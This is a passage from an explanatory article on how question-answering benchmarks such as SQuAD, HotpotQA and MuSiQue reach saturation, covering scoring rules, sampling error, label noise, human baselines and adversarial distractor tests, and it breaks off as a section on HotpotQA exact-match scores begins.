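# The saturation of question-answering benchmarks and the shrinking lifespan of AI tests

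## What question-answering benchmarks measure and what saturation means

A question-answering benchmark is a fixed set of questions with reference answers and a scoring rule. Each question, together with its reference answer, is called an item. Researchers use benchmarks to compare language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn to produce text from large amounts of existing text. They give every model the same questions, score the answers by the same rule and report a number, usually a percentage.

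*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow et al., 2025) describes the course these benchmarks tend to follow. Someone publishes a test on which current models score below 50 percent. Scores climb and then flatten out, often at around 90 to 95 percent. Researchers declare the benchmark saturated, attribute the remaining errors to faulty questions, and move on to something harder. Whether they are right to do so depends on what the score measured and on which of several things they mean by "saturated".

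### Where the answer has to come from

The designers of a benchmark decide what a model may consult, and this choice changes the task. This section uses an example from HotpotQA, a set of 112,779 questions that Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *HOTPOTQA*, built from Wikipedia. The question concerns a musician in the rock band Mother Love Bone who died shortly before its album "Apple" came out, and asks which band he had belonged to earlier. The Wikipedia paragraph on Mother Love Bone identifies him as the singer Andrew Wood. A paragraph on a different album, *Return to Olympus*, gives the answer by naming Wood as the singer of Malfunkshun. Researchers call this a multi-hop question because the answer depends on facts from two or more documents.

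In the easiest setting, usually called reading comprehension, the model receives a passage along with the question. In *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), every question comes with one Wikipedia paragraph, and the answer is a run of words from that paragraph.

HotpotQA has a "distractor" setting that is one step harder. The model gets the two paragraphs it needs, shuffled together with eight others that a word-matching search of Wikipedia returned for the same question. In the "full wiki" setting, the system is given no paragraphs and has to find the right ones among the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles, more than five million of them. This is called open-domain question answering. The baseline model that Yang and colleagues trained had a token F1 score (defined below) of 58 on the development questions with distractors and 34 on the same questions with the full wiki.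 They attributed most of the drop to the difficulty of finding both paragraphs.

In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) compare the open-domain setting to an open-book exam. They use a closed-book setting instead, in which the model sees only the question and must answer from what it learned in training, so the test mostly measures stored knowledge. A model that absorbed an article on Andrew Wood during training may answer "Malfunkshun" without combining any facts, so a question written to require two steps may not require both for every model.

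The newest setting gives the model a search tool and lets it decide how to use it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that older systems with access to documents typically retrieved once and answered once, and could not recover from a poor first query. A search agent instead works in a loop, as described in *Agentic-R* (2026). The model writes down what it still needs to know, issues a query, reads the passages returned, and repeats this until it judges that it has enough to answer. For the Mother Love Bone question, it might look up who died before "Apple" came out, read the name Andrew Wood, and then search for Wood's earlier bands.

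A percentage score is almost meaningless without the test conditions. Scoring 50% closed-book, with no source text, may be more impressive than scoring 90% on the same questions with the passage supplied.

### From an answer to a score

Rajpurkar and colleagues scored SQuAD with two rules that HotpotQA and many other benchmarks later adopted. Both rules first normalise the text by ignoring capitalisation, punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the".

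Exact match gives 1 if the normalised answer is identical to a reference answer and 0 otherwise. Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Precision is the share of the words in the model's answer that also occur in the reference, recall is the share of the reference's words that occur in the model's answer, and F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

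Where an item has several reference answers, the best match counts. The benchmark score is the average over all items.

Suppose a model answers the HotpotQA question with "The band was Malfunkshun". The HotpotQA scoring script, *hotpot_evaluate_v1.py*, puts everything in lower case and deletes "the", leaving "band was malfunkshun". The reference is just "malfunkshun", so exact match is 0 even though the answer is fully correct. One of the answer's three words is in the reference, so precision is 1/3. The reference's only word is in the answer, so recall is 1. F1 is 2 × 1/3 × 1 divided by 4/3, or 0.5.

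F1 can also give a wrong answer too much credit. One reference answer in SQuAD is the date "19 October 1512". A model that answered "19 October 1521" would match two of the three words and get an F1 of 0.67, higher than the score for the correct sentence about Malfunkshun. The HotpotQA script has a separate rule for yes-or-no answers, which gives an F1 of 0 if the reference is "yes" and the model writes "yes, both of them".

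These rules made sense for the systems of 2016, which copied a span of words out of a passage. Chatbots answer in sentences, so the rules partly measure how brief their answers are. *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026) reports an example from LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations. Average F1 rose from 18.7 to 52.9 percent when only the instruction on how to answer changed and the model stayed the same.

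The common remedy is an LLM judge, a second language model that decides whether the answer means the same as the reference. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (Ho, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested a judge that receives the question, the reference, the model's answer and the source passage, and outputs CORRECT or INCORRECT. It would accept "The band was Malfunkshun". Judges can also be instructed to be strict. The instructions in *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) allow synonyms but reject an answer that offers two conflicting candidates, even though such an answer would earn some F1 credit. On single-answer factual questions, that judge agreed with a human annotator 98 percent of the time.

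A judge's reliability depends on the model used. Ho and colleagues compared three judges with human verdicts on 1,288 answers, some of them from HotpotQA. The best judge's verdicts had an average correlation of 0.85 with the human ones. The weakest judge's correlation was 0.65, still higher than 0.40 for F1 and 0.22 for exact match. The judges did worse on job titles than on numbers. Using a judge also makes the score depend on a second model, so two laboratories with different judges may get different scores for the same answers.

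None of the three methods measures how the model reached its answer. *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2020) shows a HotpotQA system that gets a perfect answer F1 even though its explanation leaves out the one sentence that contains the answer.

### Sampling error and the ceiling

A benchmark is a sample. Its questions stand in for all the questions of that kind that someone could have written, and another draw would have produced a slightly different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error, the typical size of this accident of the draw, for items that are either right or wrong. With a score of s on n items it is

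√(s × (1 − s) / n)

A score of 95 percent on 500 items has a standard error of √(0.95 × 0.05 / 500) = 0.0097, or about one percentage point. The usual 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from about 93.1 to 96.9 percent.

Suppose a second model scores 97 percent on the same 500 items, compared with the first model's 95 percent. Calculated from the two percentages alone, the standard error of the difference is about 1.2 points. A gap has to exceed roughly 2.4 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so two points is not enough. Miller recommends comparing the models item by item instead, since models tend to get the same questions wrong. Here the first model made 25 mistakes and the second made 15. If they share ten of those, the standard error falls to 0.9 points, and the two-point gap is just large enough to make chance unlikely. However,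 most leaderboard readers do not have the item-by-item results.

Larger benchmarks can detect smaller differences in score. Under assumptions that Miller calls reasonable, a benchmark needs about 970 items to detect a true difference of three points four times out of five. This is the basis for the advice that new benchmarks should contain at least 1,000 items. But the calculation assumes that the items are independent, and many questions in SQuAD share a paragraph. On DROP, another reading benchmark whose questions share passages, accounting for this tripled the standard error.

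Benchmarks can also contain errors, which adding more items of the same quality does not fix. Vendrow and colleagues give an example from a set of school arithmetic problems. The question says "You had 14 bags with equal number of cookies" and asks how many bags of cookies there are, but the reference answer is 2. Other items contradict themselves, allow several defensible answers, or lack information needed to solve them. Such label noise lowers the ceiling, the highest score that a perfect answerer could get. If 15 of 500 reference answers are wrong, someone who answers every question correctly scores 97 percent.

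The scoring rule affects the ceiling too. Roberts and colleagues mention a question about where the United States launches its space shuttles, for which the only reference answer was "florida". Under exact match, "Kennedy Space Center" is an error. (How much exact match understates accuracy in practice is a large part of the story of Natural Questions, the benchmark this item comes from.)

Usually nobody knows a benchmark's exact ceiling, because finding it means checking the items by hand. A model stuck at 95 percent may therefore still be below it. Vendrow and colleagues checked samples from fifteen older benchmarks, including HotpotQA. On most of the fifteen, label noise accounted for more than half of the apparent model failures. The rest were real mistakes on easy questions, which the noise had hidden.

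### Three meanings of saturation

People who call a benchmark saturated may mean that models have passed the human baseline, that they are close to the ceiling, or that the benchmark can no longer distinguish the best models. These conditions often occur together but can occur separately. The invented scores below are for benchmarks with 5,000 independent items and a ceiling of 98 percent. With that many items, a 1.5-point gap between two models near the top is far outside sampling error, while a 0.3-point gap is well within it.

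| What has happened | Human baseline | Three best models |
|---|---|---|
| Models have passed the human baseline, nothing more | 75 | 88, 84, 80 |
| The best model is near the ceiling, nothing more | 97.5 | 97.0, 95.5, 94.0 |
| The best models are indistinguishable, nothing more | 85 | 61.2, 60.8, 60.5 |
| The best models are indistinguishable and near the ceiling | 97.5 | 97.3, 97.1, 97.0 |

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, reserve the word "saturation" for the situation in the last row, where the top models are statistically alike and also close to the ceiling. That is the sense used from here on. (They also turn it into a numerical index, with the best observed score standing in for the unknown ceiling.)

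The definition deliberately leaves out the human baseline, because human scores are often missing or measured inconsistently, and a benchmark on which every model beats people can still rank the models. HotpotQA shows how much a human baseline can depend on the way it is calculated. Yang and colleagues took 1,000 items and had at least three more crowd workers answer each one. When they scored the original question writer against the new workers, human F1 was 91.4. When they scored each worker against all the others and kept the best result for each item, it was 98.8. A model that scored 95 would be above human level by the first calculation and below it by the second, even though the items and workers were the same. A claim that a model is "superhuman" therefore applies only to the people tested and the conditions, including the scoring method, under which the baseline was measured.

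When models bunch together at around 61 percent, far below the ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated. It no longer separates the models, but none of them has mastered the task. The cause may be a weakness that all current models share, too few items, or a defect in the test. Akhtar and colleagues point out that a benchmark may start to separate models again when a new kind arrives, such as one that reasons at length or uses tools. A saturated benchmark has little room for that. On the 500-item test with a ceiling of 97 percent, a model at 95 percent could eliminate every remaining real error and gain only two points, and the two scores alone would not be enough to establish that it had improved.

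A benchmark's disappearance from announcements of new models is weak evidence of saturation. The reported results for GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 omit MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge on which several leading models have scored above 90 percent. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) attributes this partly to saturation, but cautions that developers also drop benchmarks because of cost, strategy or positioning.

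Saturation is a problem for someone who needs to choose between two models, but it can also be good news. If the test was valid, meaning that it measured the ability it was meant to measure, and the models reached the ceiling because they can do the task, then the benchmark has served its purpose. A test of single-digit multiplication on which every model scores 100 percent cannot rank the models, but they don't need to be ranked on that skill. Establishing that a test was valid is hard, because a model can also score highly by exploiting clues in the wording of the questions or by having seen the answers in training.

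## SQuAD: scores above the human baseline, and what they hid

In January 2018, Microsoft and Alibaba each submitted a program that beat the human exact-match score on SQuAD, Stanford's benchmark of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, released a year and a half earlier. The human score was too low, and the programs' abilities too limited, to support news reports that computers now read better than people. Still, SQuAD remained informative for longer than the headlines implied.

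### The questions and the human baseline

Rajpurkar and colleagues drew 536 articles at random from the 10,000 English Wikipedia articles with the highest PageRank, a measure of how heavily other pages link to a page. They paid crowd workers $9 an hour to spend about four minutes on each paragraph, writing up to five questions and highlighting the answers. They encouraged workers to ask hard questions in their own words and blocked copying and pasting. This made it harder for a program to find the answer by looking for a repeated phrase.

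About a tenth of the articles went into a test set that Stanford kept secret. Teams sent in their code and Stanford ran it, so nobody could train on the 9,533 test questions of version 1.1. In *CS224n Competition on The Stanford Question Answering Dataset with CodaLab*, Rajpurkar, Koo and Liang (2017) counted more than 17 teams by April 2017 and described human-level performance as an open challenge.

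For the human baseline, at least two more workers answered each test question, at a suggested speed of five questions in two minutes. Rajpurkar and colleagues treated the second answer to each question as the human answer and scored it against the others. Human performance on the first version of the test set was 77.0 percent exact match and 86.8 F1. Stanford's leaderboard for version 1.1 lists the human scores that every later model had to beat as 82.304 exact match and 91.221 F1.

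This method understates what a careful reader can do. The workers had 24 seconds per question and no feedback on how SQuAD answers usually look, while the models trained on more than 87,000 examples. Most of the human "errors" were disagreements about where an answer begins and ends. If one worker highlights "monsoon trough" and the reference is "movement of the monsoon trough", exact match is 0 and F1 is 0.67, although both workers understood the passage. The researchers also took the human answer from the pool of reference answers, so it had one fewer reference to match than a model's answer did.

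*Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) acknowledged that scoring a single person had probably underestimated human performance. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) took a majority vote among three workers on 1,000 questions and got 92.6 F1. For *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020), Miller, Krauth and colleagues answered about 1,000 questions themselves and averaged 95.1, after each had practised on 500 training questions and checked their results against the reference answers. However, *NewsQA* (2016), which introduced a competing benchmark, used another method and reported a human F1 of only 80.7 on SQuAD.

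### Passing the baseline in 2018

Microsoft Research Asia's r-net+ was the first program to exceed the human exact-match score, with 82.650 on 3 January 2018. Alibaba's SLQA+ followed on 5 January with 82.440. Both were ensembles, which combine the outputs of several trained models.

On 9,533 questions, r-net+ had 33 more exact matches than the human baseline and SLQA+ had 13 more, leads of 0.35 and 0.14 percentage points. The standard error of such a difference, calculated from the percentages alone, is about 0.55 points, so sampling error could easily account for either lead.

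On F1, both programs still trailed the human baseline, at 88.5 and 88.6 against 91.2. This would be expected if people usually found the right phrase but drew its boundaries differently from the reference answer. Exact match gives no credit for such an answer and F1 gives partial credit, which would explain why the programs overtook people on exact match first.

Little of this reached the public. Alizila's *Alibaba AI Model Tops Humans in Reading Comprehension* presented Alibaba's result as the first time a machine had beaten people on the test. *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018), a Bloomberg story in Fortune, described a quiz of more than 100,000 questions, but that is the size of the whole dataset, including the training questions. Full Fact (2018), a British fact-checking organisation, rejected the claim that computers were getting better than humans at reading and quoted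 the test's creator: "Even elementary school reading comprehensions are harder".

No system passed the human F1 baseline until the autumn. A Microsoft ensemble called nlnet missed it by 0.02 points on 9 September and passed it on 26 September with a score of 91.677. Nine days later, Google submitted an ensemble of BERT models that scored 93.160. BERT had learned from a large amount of ordinary text before training on SQuAD.

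Whether September 2018 was the date on which programs passed people depends on which people. Against the other human estimates, the Stanford leaderboard gives quite different dates:

| How the human score was obtained | Human F1 | First listed entry above it |
|---|---|---|
| The method in *NewsQA* | 80.7 | January 2017 |
| One worker against the others (official baseline) | 91.2 | September 2018 |
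| Majority vote of three workers | 92.6 | October 2018 |
| Researchers after practice | 95.1 | April 2020 |

The dates are approximate because the human baselines come from different samples of questions, while the leaderboard uses the secret test set. Still, the choice of baseline changes the date when models passed it by more than three years.

### What the high scores rested on

Six months before the January headlines, Jia and Liang tested whether SQuAD programs understood the passages or mostly looked for text that resembled the question. They added one sentence to the end of a paragraph. The sentence resembled the question but did not answer it, so the correct answer stayed the same.

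In their main procedure, AddSent, a program first changes key words in a question so that it is about something else. In "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", for example, ABC becomes NBC and "domestic" becomes "foreign". The program then picks a fake answer of roughly the right grammatical type, here "Central Park", and turns the altered question into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Crowd workers correct the grammar and discard sentences that contradict the real answer. Finally, AddSent tests the model on each remaining sentence (at most five) and keeps the one that produces the worst answer.

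One SQuAD question asks which quarterback was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII. The accompanying paragraph gives the answer, John Elway, and an ensemble called BiDAF got it right. When Jia and Liang added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" to the paragraph, BiDAF changed its answer to Jeff Dean.

Adding a distracting sentence to each SQuAD passage lowered the average F1 of sixteen published models from 75.4 to 36.4. When the four main models changed a correct answer to a wrong one, the new answer came from the added sentence 96.6 percent of the time.

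People's F1 scores fell too, from 92.6 to 79.5. AddSent keeps the worst of several attempts, so occasional slips can lower a person's score. Jia and Liang therefore also tried adding a single approved sentence chosen at random. Human F1 then fell only 3.4 points, to 89.2, while the sixteen models averaged about 47.

Training on such distracting sentences helped less than it first seemed to. A retrained BiDAF model's score on AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4. But when Jia and Liang moved the added sentence to the start of the paragraph and used different fake answers, the retrained model scored 39.2, hardly better than the original model's 34.3. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence of a paragraph and to reject names used as fake answers in training, such as Jeff Dean.

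Paragraphs like this may be too unnatural for the failures to be good evidence about ordinary use. Miller and colleagues avoided this problem by repeating the SQuAD procedure, with the same instructions and interface, to make four new test sets: one from other Wikipedia articles and one each from New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon product reviews. They then ran more than 100 leaderboard programs on all four.

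The programs did almost as well on the new Wikipedia questions as on the original ones. XLNet, the best of them, lost 2.7 points, and so did the human readers. Teams had tuned their programs against the same test set for years, but Miller and colleagues found no sign that this tuning explained any of the progress. The high scores reflected real skill, at least on questions of this kind about Wikipedia.

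The programs' skill carried over only partly to other writing. Compared with SQuAD, their scores fell by an average of 3.8 points on the newspaper articles, 14.0 on Reddit and 17.4 on the Amazon reviews, while human scores fell by 0.1, 2.9 and 3.0. XLNet and the human readers had tied at 95.1 on the original benchmark, but on the Amazon reviews XLNet scored 81.7 and the humans 92.1.

However, programs that did better on SQuAD generally also did better on the other texts. Each extra point on SQuAD went with about 1.4 more points on the reviews. The pattern continued, less neatly, above the official human baseline. A BERT model with 92.7 on SQuAD got 80.8 on the reviews, and a variant of XLNet with 94.9 got 85.7. So higher SQuAD scores were still informative above the human baseline.

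### Questions without an answer

Every question in SQuAD 1.1 has an answer in its paragraph. A program can therefore pick the phrase that seems most related to the question without checking whether the text supports it. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang blamed this guarantee for part of the weakness, and in June 2018 they presented SQuAD 2.0, which adds 53,775 questions that their paragraphs do not answer.

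Crowd workers wrote the unanswerable questions to look answerable. Each question had to refer to things in the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a wrong answer of the right type. For example, one paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty on whaling without naming it, then mentions the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The question is "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?", and the tempting wrong answer is the Bald Eagle Protection Act. Models found it much easier to detect questions that a program had made unanswerable by swapping names or by pairing a question with the wrong paragraph.

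On SQuAD 2.0, a model earns 1 point for abstaining on an unanswerable question and 0 for any other response. The models that Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang tested estimated the probability that a question had no answer and abstained when it exceeded a threshold. The best of them scored 66.3 F1, compared with 85.8 for the same architecture on SQuAD 1.1. A program that always abstained would have scored 48.9, because almost half the test questions are unanswerable.

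This time the researchers computed the human baseline more carefully, by majority vote over an average of 4.8 answers per question. Humans scored 86.8 percent exact match and 89.5 F1, 23 F1 points ahead of the best model.

The human lead lasted nine months. BERT scored 83.1 F1 in November 2018, and on 20 March 2019 a BERT-based ensemble from a joint laboratory of the Harbin Institute of Technology and the company iFLYTEK passed both human scores. Its F1 margin was 0.022 points, equivalent to about two questions out of 8,862. The top entry on the Stanford leaderboard, from June 2021, scores 90.9 percent on exact match and 93.2 on F1.

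By then the five highest exact-match scores were within 0.3 points of each other, about one standard error, so the leaderboard could no longer rank the best systems. Whether SQuAD 2.0 was saturated or had only stagnated depends on its ceiling. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang had found that 7 of 100 sampled "unanswerable" questions did have an answer. If that rate holds for the whole test set, these questions alone lower the ceiling by more than three points. The sample is too small for a precise estimate, and it does not cover other kinds of faulty question.

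### The cleaned version

In 2025 Vendrow and colleagues took 250 random SQuAD 2.0 items and inspected by hand every one that any of several leading models got wrong. They removed 86 as bad and kept 164, after correcting the reference answers of 4. Some of the discarded questions have too many defensible answers, such as what an edict "did" for the Huguenots. Others barely make sense, like "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?", which a worker had apparently produced by changing one word of an answerable question.

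A program could still score above 66 percent by matching the reference answers to bad questions, as the systems of 2021 must often have done. They had trained on some 130,000 SQuAD items and had probably learned the habits of the people who wrote them, for instance that an oddly negated question tends to be unanswerable. General-purpose chatbots are less likely to have learned those habits. The 24 models that Vendrow and colleagues tested, current as of January 2025, averaged 56.2 errors on the original 250 items and 9.9 on the 164 that remained, so about four-fifths of the apparent failures were due to the benchmark.

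The remaining failures were real, and their number varied widely between models. Two versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the fewest errors, 3 each. OpenAI's o1, set to high reasoning effort, made 5, or 3 percent. OpenAI's smaller o3-mini, also set to high, made 35, or 21 percent, by far the most of any model. A general weakness in reading is an unlikely explanation, because o3-mini made only 3 errors on 209 cleaned items from DROP. Trouble with abstaining would fit better, but the error counts alone cannot establish that.

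In one item, the passage explains that contractors must have existing utility lines marked before they dig a foundation, which makes damage to the lines less likely. The question is "What does digging a foundation prevent damage to?" The passage gives no answer, because marking the lines prevents damage, while digging risks it. Twenty of the 24 models, including o1 and o3-mini at their high settings, answered with the utility lines. They made the same mistake as BiDAF did with Jeff Dean, choosing a phrase that fit the words of the question but not the meaning of the sentence.

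Nearly six years after a program passed the human baseline on SQuAD 2.0, far more capable models had still not mastered the task. The test was also still useful for comparing models. With the bad items removed, 164 questions were enough to separate o1 from o3-mini by more than five standard errors.

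## HotpotQA: questions that need two documents

A program can answer most SQuAD questions by matching them to a single sentence. Yang and colleagues built HotpotQA in 2018 to test whether programs could also combine facts from two Wikipedia articles. Systems trained on the benchmark improved quickly for about a year, then more slowly, and none on the official leaderboard reached the human baseline. Yet in early 2025 several chatbots correctly answered every question in a cleaned sample. Both results are sound, but faulty questions and strict scoring explain a good part of the leaderboard shortfall, and the chatbots were given an easier version of the task.

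### From hyperlinks to questions

In pilot studies, crowd workers given arbitrary sets of paragraphs struggled to write meaningful questions about them. Yang and colleagues therefore looked for pairs of related paragraphs. They built a directed graph of all the articles in the English Wikipedia, with an arrow from article a to article b wherever the first paragraph of a links to b.

A link from the Radiohead article to the Thom Yorke article, for instance, suggests the question "when was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?" The reader has to find Yorke's name in the first article and his date of birth in the second. Yang and colleagues call Yorke the bridge entity. Some articles make poor bridges. Thousands of articles link to a country without having much in common with it, and crowd workers cannot easily write questions about something as technical as the IPv4 protocol. Yang and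 colleagues therefore chose bridges only from hand-picked categories of popular pages.

Three times out of four, the procedure gave the worker a bridge pair. Otherwise it drew two articles from one of 42 lists of similar things, and the worker wrote a question comparing them, such as whether Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant played for more NBA teams. It is easy to write a comparison question that needs only one of the articles. For example, someone who has read only the Iron Maiden article can answer "Is Iron Maiden or AC/DC from the UK?" Partly for this reason, the researchers added yes-or-no questions, such as whether the two bands come from the same country, which a reader needs both articles to answer.

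Workers also marked the sentences that a reader needs to reach the answer, which the researchers call supporting facts. A system can then earn a separate score for finding those sentences, and a joint score for getting both parts right. For the joint F1, the scoring script multiplies the two precisions and the two recalls before combining them:

joint precision = answer precision × supporting-fact precision

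joint recall = answer recall × supporting-fact recall

A system that gives the perfect answer but finds only half the supporting sentences has a joint recall of 0.5.

Yang and colleagues then sorted the questions by difficulty. They set aside 18,089 questions from prolific workers whose questions mostly needed only one of the two paragraphs. They ran three-fold cross-validation on the rest, training a model on two thirds of the questions, testing it on the other third, and rotating the thirds until every question had been tested. The model answered 56,814 of them, or 60 percent, correctly and with high confidence, and these went into the training data. The development set and the two test sets, with 7,405 questions each, came entirely from the remaining 37,876.

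This filtering made HotpotQA hard for the systems of 2018 almost by definition, and filtering against current models is one reason benchmarks can wear out quickly. The filter did not select for questions with more steps. By the researchers' count, 92.0 percent of the development questions needed several steps, compared with 93.3 percent of those the model had found easy. But the filter may have concentrated faulty questions in the test sets. If a reference answer is wrong, a good model will usually fail to match it, so the question will be classed as hard.

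The researchers' baseline model scored 58.99 F1 on the test questions with distractors and 34.40 over all of Wikipedia, compared with a human baseline of 91.40. Bridge questions accounted for almost all of the drop between the two settings. On the development set, F1 fell from 59.1 to 30.4 on bridge questions but only from 55.1 to 50.7 on comparison questions. Comparison questions usually name both of the articles needed to answer them, but bridge questions often name only one, so a search for the words of the question tends to miss the other. The baseline searched only once, and its top ten results included just 56 percent of the paragraphs it needed.

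### Fast progress in 2019, then a plateau

The table shows how quickly trained systems closed the gap, using the highest answer F1 that any system on the official HotpotQA leaderboard had reached by the end of each year.

| End of | With distractors | All of Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 68.1 | 38.1 |
| 2019 | 82.2 | 73.0 |
| 2020 | 83.0 | 79.9 |
| 2021 | 83.6 | 80.5 |
| 2022 | 84.9 | 80.5 |
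| 2023 | 85.0 | 80.5 |

With distractors, much of the rise in scores came from better pretrained models such as BERT. One system, EPS, scored 73.3 with BERT in April 2019, 76.4 with a larger BERT in May, and 79.1 by October with a BERT trained on a slightly different pretraining task. Another, HGN, rose from 79.4 to 82.2 between September and December when its developers switched to a larger pretrained model. The developers may have made other changes too, but the same pattern appears in several systems that the leaderboard lists in both base and large sizes.

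To answer questions from all of Wikipedia, systems also had to get better at searching. In September 2019 an entry called Graph-based Recurrent Retriever scored 68.9, more than 11 points above the previous best. It used the first paragraph it found to choose the next one, and it followed the hyperlinks between articles. Following links probably suited HotpotQA unusually well, because Yang and colleagues had used the same kind of links to create most of the questions. Other teams soon built retrievers that searched in steps without relying on links. The gap between the best scores in the two settings fell from 26 points in October 2018 to 3 points by the end of May 2021, so finding the paragraphs had almost stopped limiting scores.

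Progress then slowed. The best distractor score rose by 23 points in the fourteen months to December 2019, but by less than 3 in the next three years and eight months. As of June 2025 the leader was still Beam Retrieval, a system from August 2023 with 72.7 percent exact match and 85.0 F1. The top four systems were too close to rank reliably, because their exact-match scores lay within 0.8 points of each other, about one standard error of the difference on 7,405 questions.

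SQuAD's leaderboard also ended in a tie at the top, but only after programs had passed the human baseline. On HotpotQA the best system remained more than 6 points below it. The comparison is unfair to the systems, so this gap is not clear evidence of stagnation rather than saturation. A human answer was compared with those of at least three other workers and got the score of its best match, while a system has to match the single answer that the question writer gave. If the writer put "Salma Hayek Pinault", a system that answers "Salma Hayek" fails on exact match, but a person who gave the same answer would pass if any of the other workers had also written "Salma Hayek".

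HotpotQA's strictest measure requires matching both the answer and the exact set of supporting sentences. Even the original workers did this only 52.3 percent of the time, and Beam Retrieval did it 50.5 percent of the time. People who agree on an answer often disagree about which sentences were needed to reach it.

### Getting the answer from one document

Well before the plateau, researchers had begun to doubt that a good score showed any ability to combine facts. In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) trained a BERT model that read each of the ten paragraphs separately, proposed an answer from each, and kept the one from the paragraph that seemed most likely to contain an answer. Although this design prevented the model from combining information across paragraphs, it scored 67 F1, when the best system on the leaderboard had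 just under 70. According to *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026), the 2019 work implies that single-hop reasoning can answer nearly 61 percent of HotpotQA's multi-hop questions.

An example from Yang and colleagues shows how a question meant to need two paragraphs can be answered from one. The question is "Which former member of the Pittsburgh Pirates was nicknamed 'The Cobra'?" One paragraph lists several former Pirates, including Dave Parker. The other says that Parker, a former baseball player, was nicknamed "The Cobra". A reader is supposed to find the person who fits both descriptions, but the nickname alone identifies Parker, so a program doesn't need the list of Pirates.

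People can take the same shortcuts. When Min and colleagues withheld some of the paragraphs that a question was supposed to require, readers still answered more than 80 percent of the questions. In *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, Chen and Durrett (2019) found that an even more restricted model, which scored each sentence on its own, also solved many HotpotQA questions.

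Yang and colleagues had estimated that one paragraph was enough for only about 6 percent of the questions. The two estimates are so far apart largely because Yang and colleagues considered what reasoning a careful reader would need to be sure of the answer, while Min and colleagues measured how often a program could pick the right answer without that reasoning. If a question asks for a basketball team and only one of the ten paragraphs mentions one, the program does not need to identify the player the question is about.

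This kind of guess should work less well when the system has to search all of Wikipedia, where there are thousands of basketball teams. A small experiment with recent models supports that. *Profile-Then-Reason* (Enabe, 2026) compared two kinds of search agent that had the same tools for searching and reading Wikipedia. One planned all its searches in advance, while the other used ReAct, a common method in which the model reads each result before choosing its next step.

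On TriviaQA, a trivia benchmark, planning ahead worked better than ReAct for all four models that Enabe tested, but on HotpotQA, ReAct worked better for three of the four. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered 36 percent of the HotpotQA questions correctly with ReAct and 12 percent when it planned ahead. An agent that does not yet know the name of the bridge entity cannot plan a good search for it. Each test used only 50 questions, so most of the scores are rough, but a 24-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

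So a high score on the version of HotpotQA with distractors is weak evidence that a system can combine facts. The version that requires searching all of Wikipedia provides better evidence, at least for bridge questions.

### MuSiQue

Trivedi and colleagues (2022) built the MuSiQue benchmark to prevent the shortcuts. They chained together simple questions from existing datasets, so that the answer to one became part of the next, instead of asking workers to invent complicated questions. They discarded chains in which a model could answer a later question without the earlier answer. The benchmark has about 25,000 questions, each with two to four steps. A second version adds questions whose paragraphs lack a necessary fact, to detect programs that guess from partial evidence when they should abstain.

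MuSiQue's stricter construction made single-hop shortcuts less effective. A single-hop model scored about 30 F1 points lower on it than on earlier multi-hop datasets, and the gap between human and machine scores was about three times as wide.

MuSiQue has also held up better since. In *GRASP*, Jenkins, Vinayak and Hu (2026) tested several search agents on 1,000 questions from each benchmark. For each benchmark, they pooled the paragraphs from all 1,000 questions, and the agents had to find the right ones in the pool. The table shows exact-match scores for two of the agents, first with Google's Gemini 3 Flash and then with Qwen3-32B, a weaker open model.

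| Agent | Model | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRCoT + HippoRAG2 | Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8 | 47.8 |
| IRCoT + HippoRAG2 | Qwen3-32B | 60.6 | 31.6 |
| GRASP | Gemini 3 Flash | 63.1 | 50.5 |
| GRASP | Qwen3-32B | 58.4 | 36.1 |

Scores on MuSiQue are lower and differ more between the two models. Replacing Gemini 3 Flash with Qwen3-32B lowers either agent's score by 14 to 16 points on MuSiQue but by only 5 to 7 on HotpotQA. Because its scores change so little with the quality of the model, HotpotQA is not very useful for comparing models. Jenkins and colleagues call it the least informative dataset in their search experiments.

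On MuSiQue, additional steps still make questions harder. Jenkins and colleagues report that GRASP with Gemini 3 Flash answered about 56 percent of two-step questions, 50 percent of three-step questions and 34 percent of four-step questions. The agent begins by splitting a question into simpler ones, and it chose the right number of steps for 89 percent of the two-step questions but only 67 percent of the four-step ones. In a manual check of 50 questions, planning mistakes accounted for 26 percent of the errors.

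MuSiQue therefore still had room for improvement in May 2026, though probably less than a score of 50 percent suggests. Gemini 3 Flash is one of Google's lighter models, and stronger ones were available. Exact match also has the same drawbacks on MuSiQue as on other benchmarks. GRASP's F1 was 65.1, nearly 15 points above its exact match score.

### Exact match from 36 to 89 percent

Recent reports on HotpotQA seem to contradict each other. Some give strong models exact-match scores below 40 percent, and others give them scores close to 90 percent. The scores below are all labeled as HotpotQA exact match.

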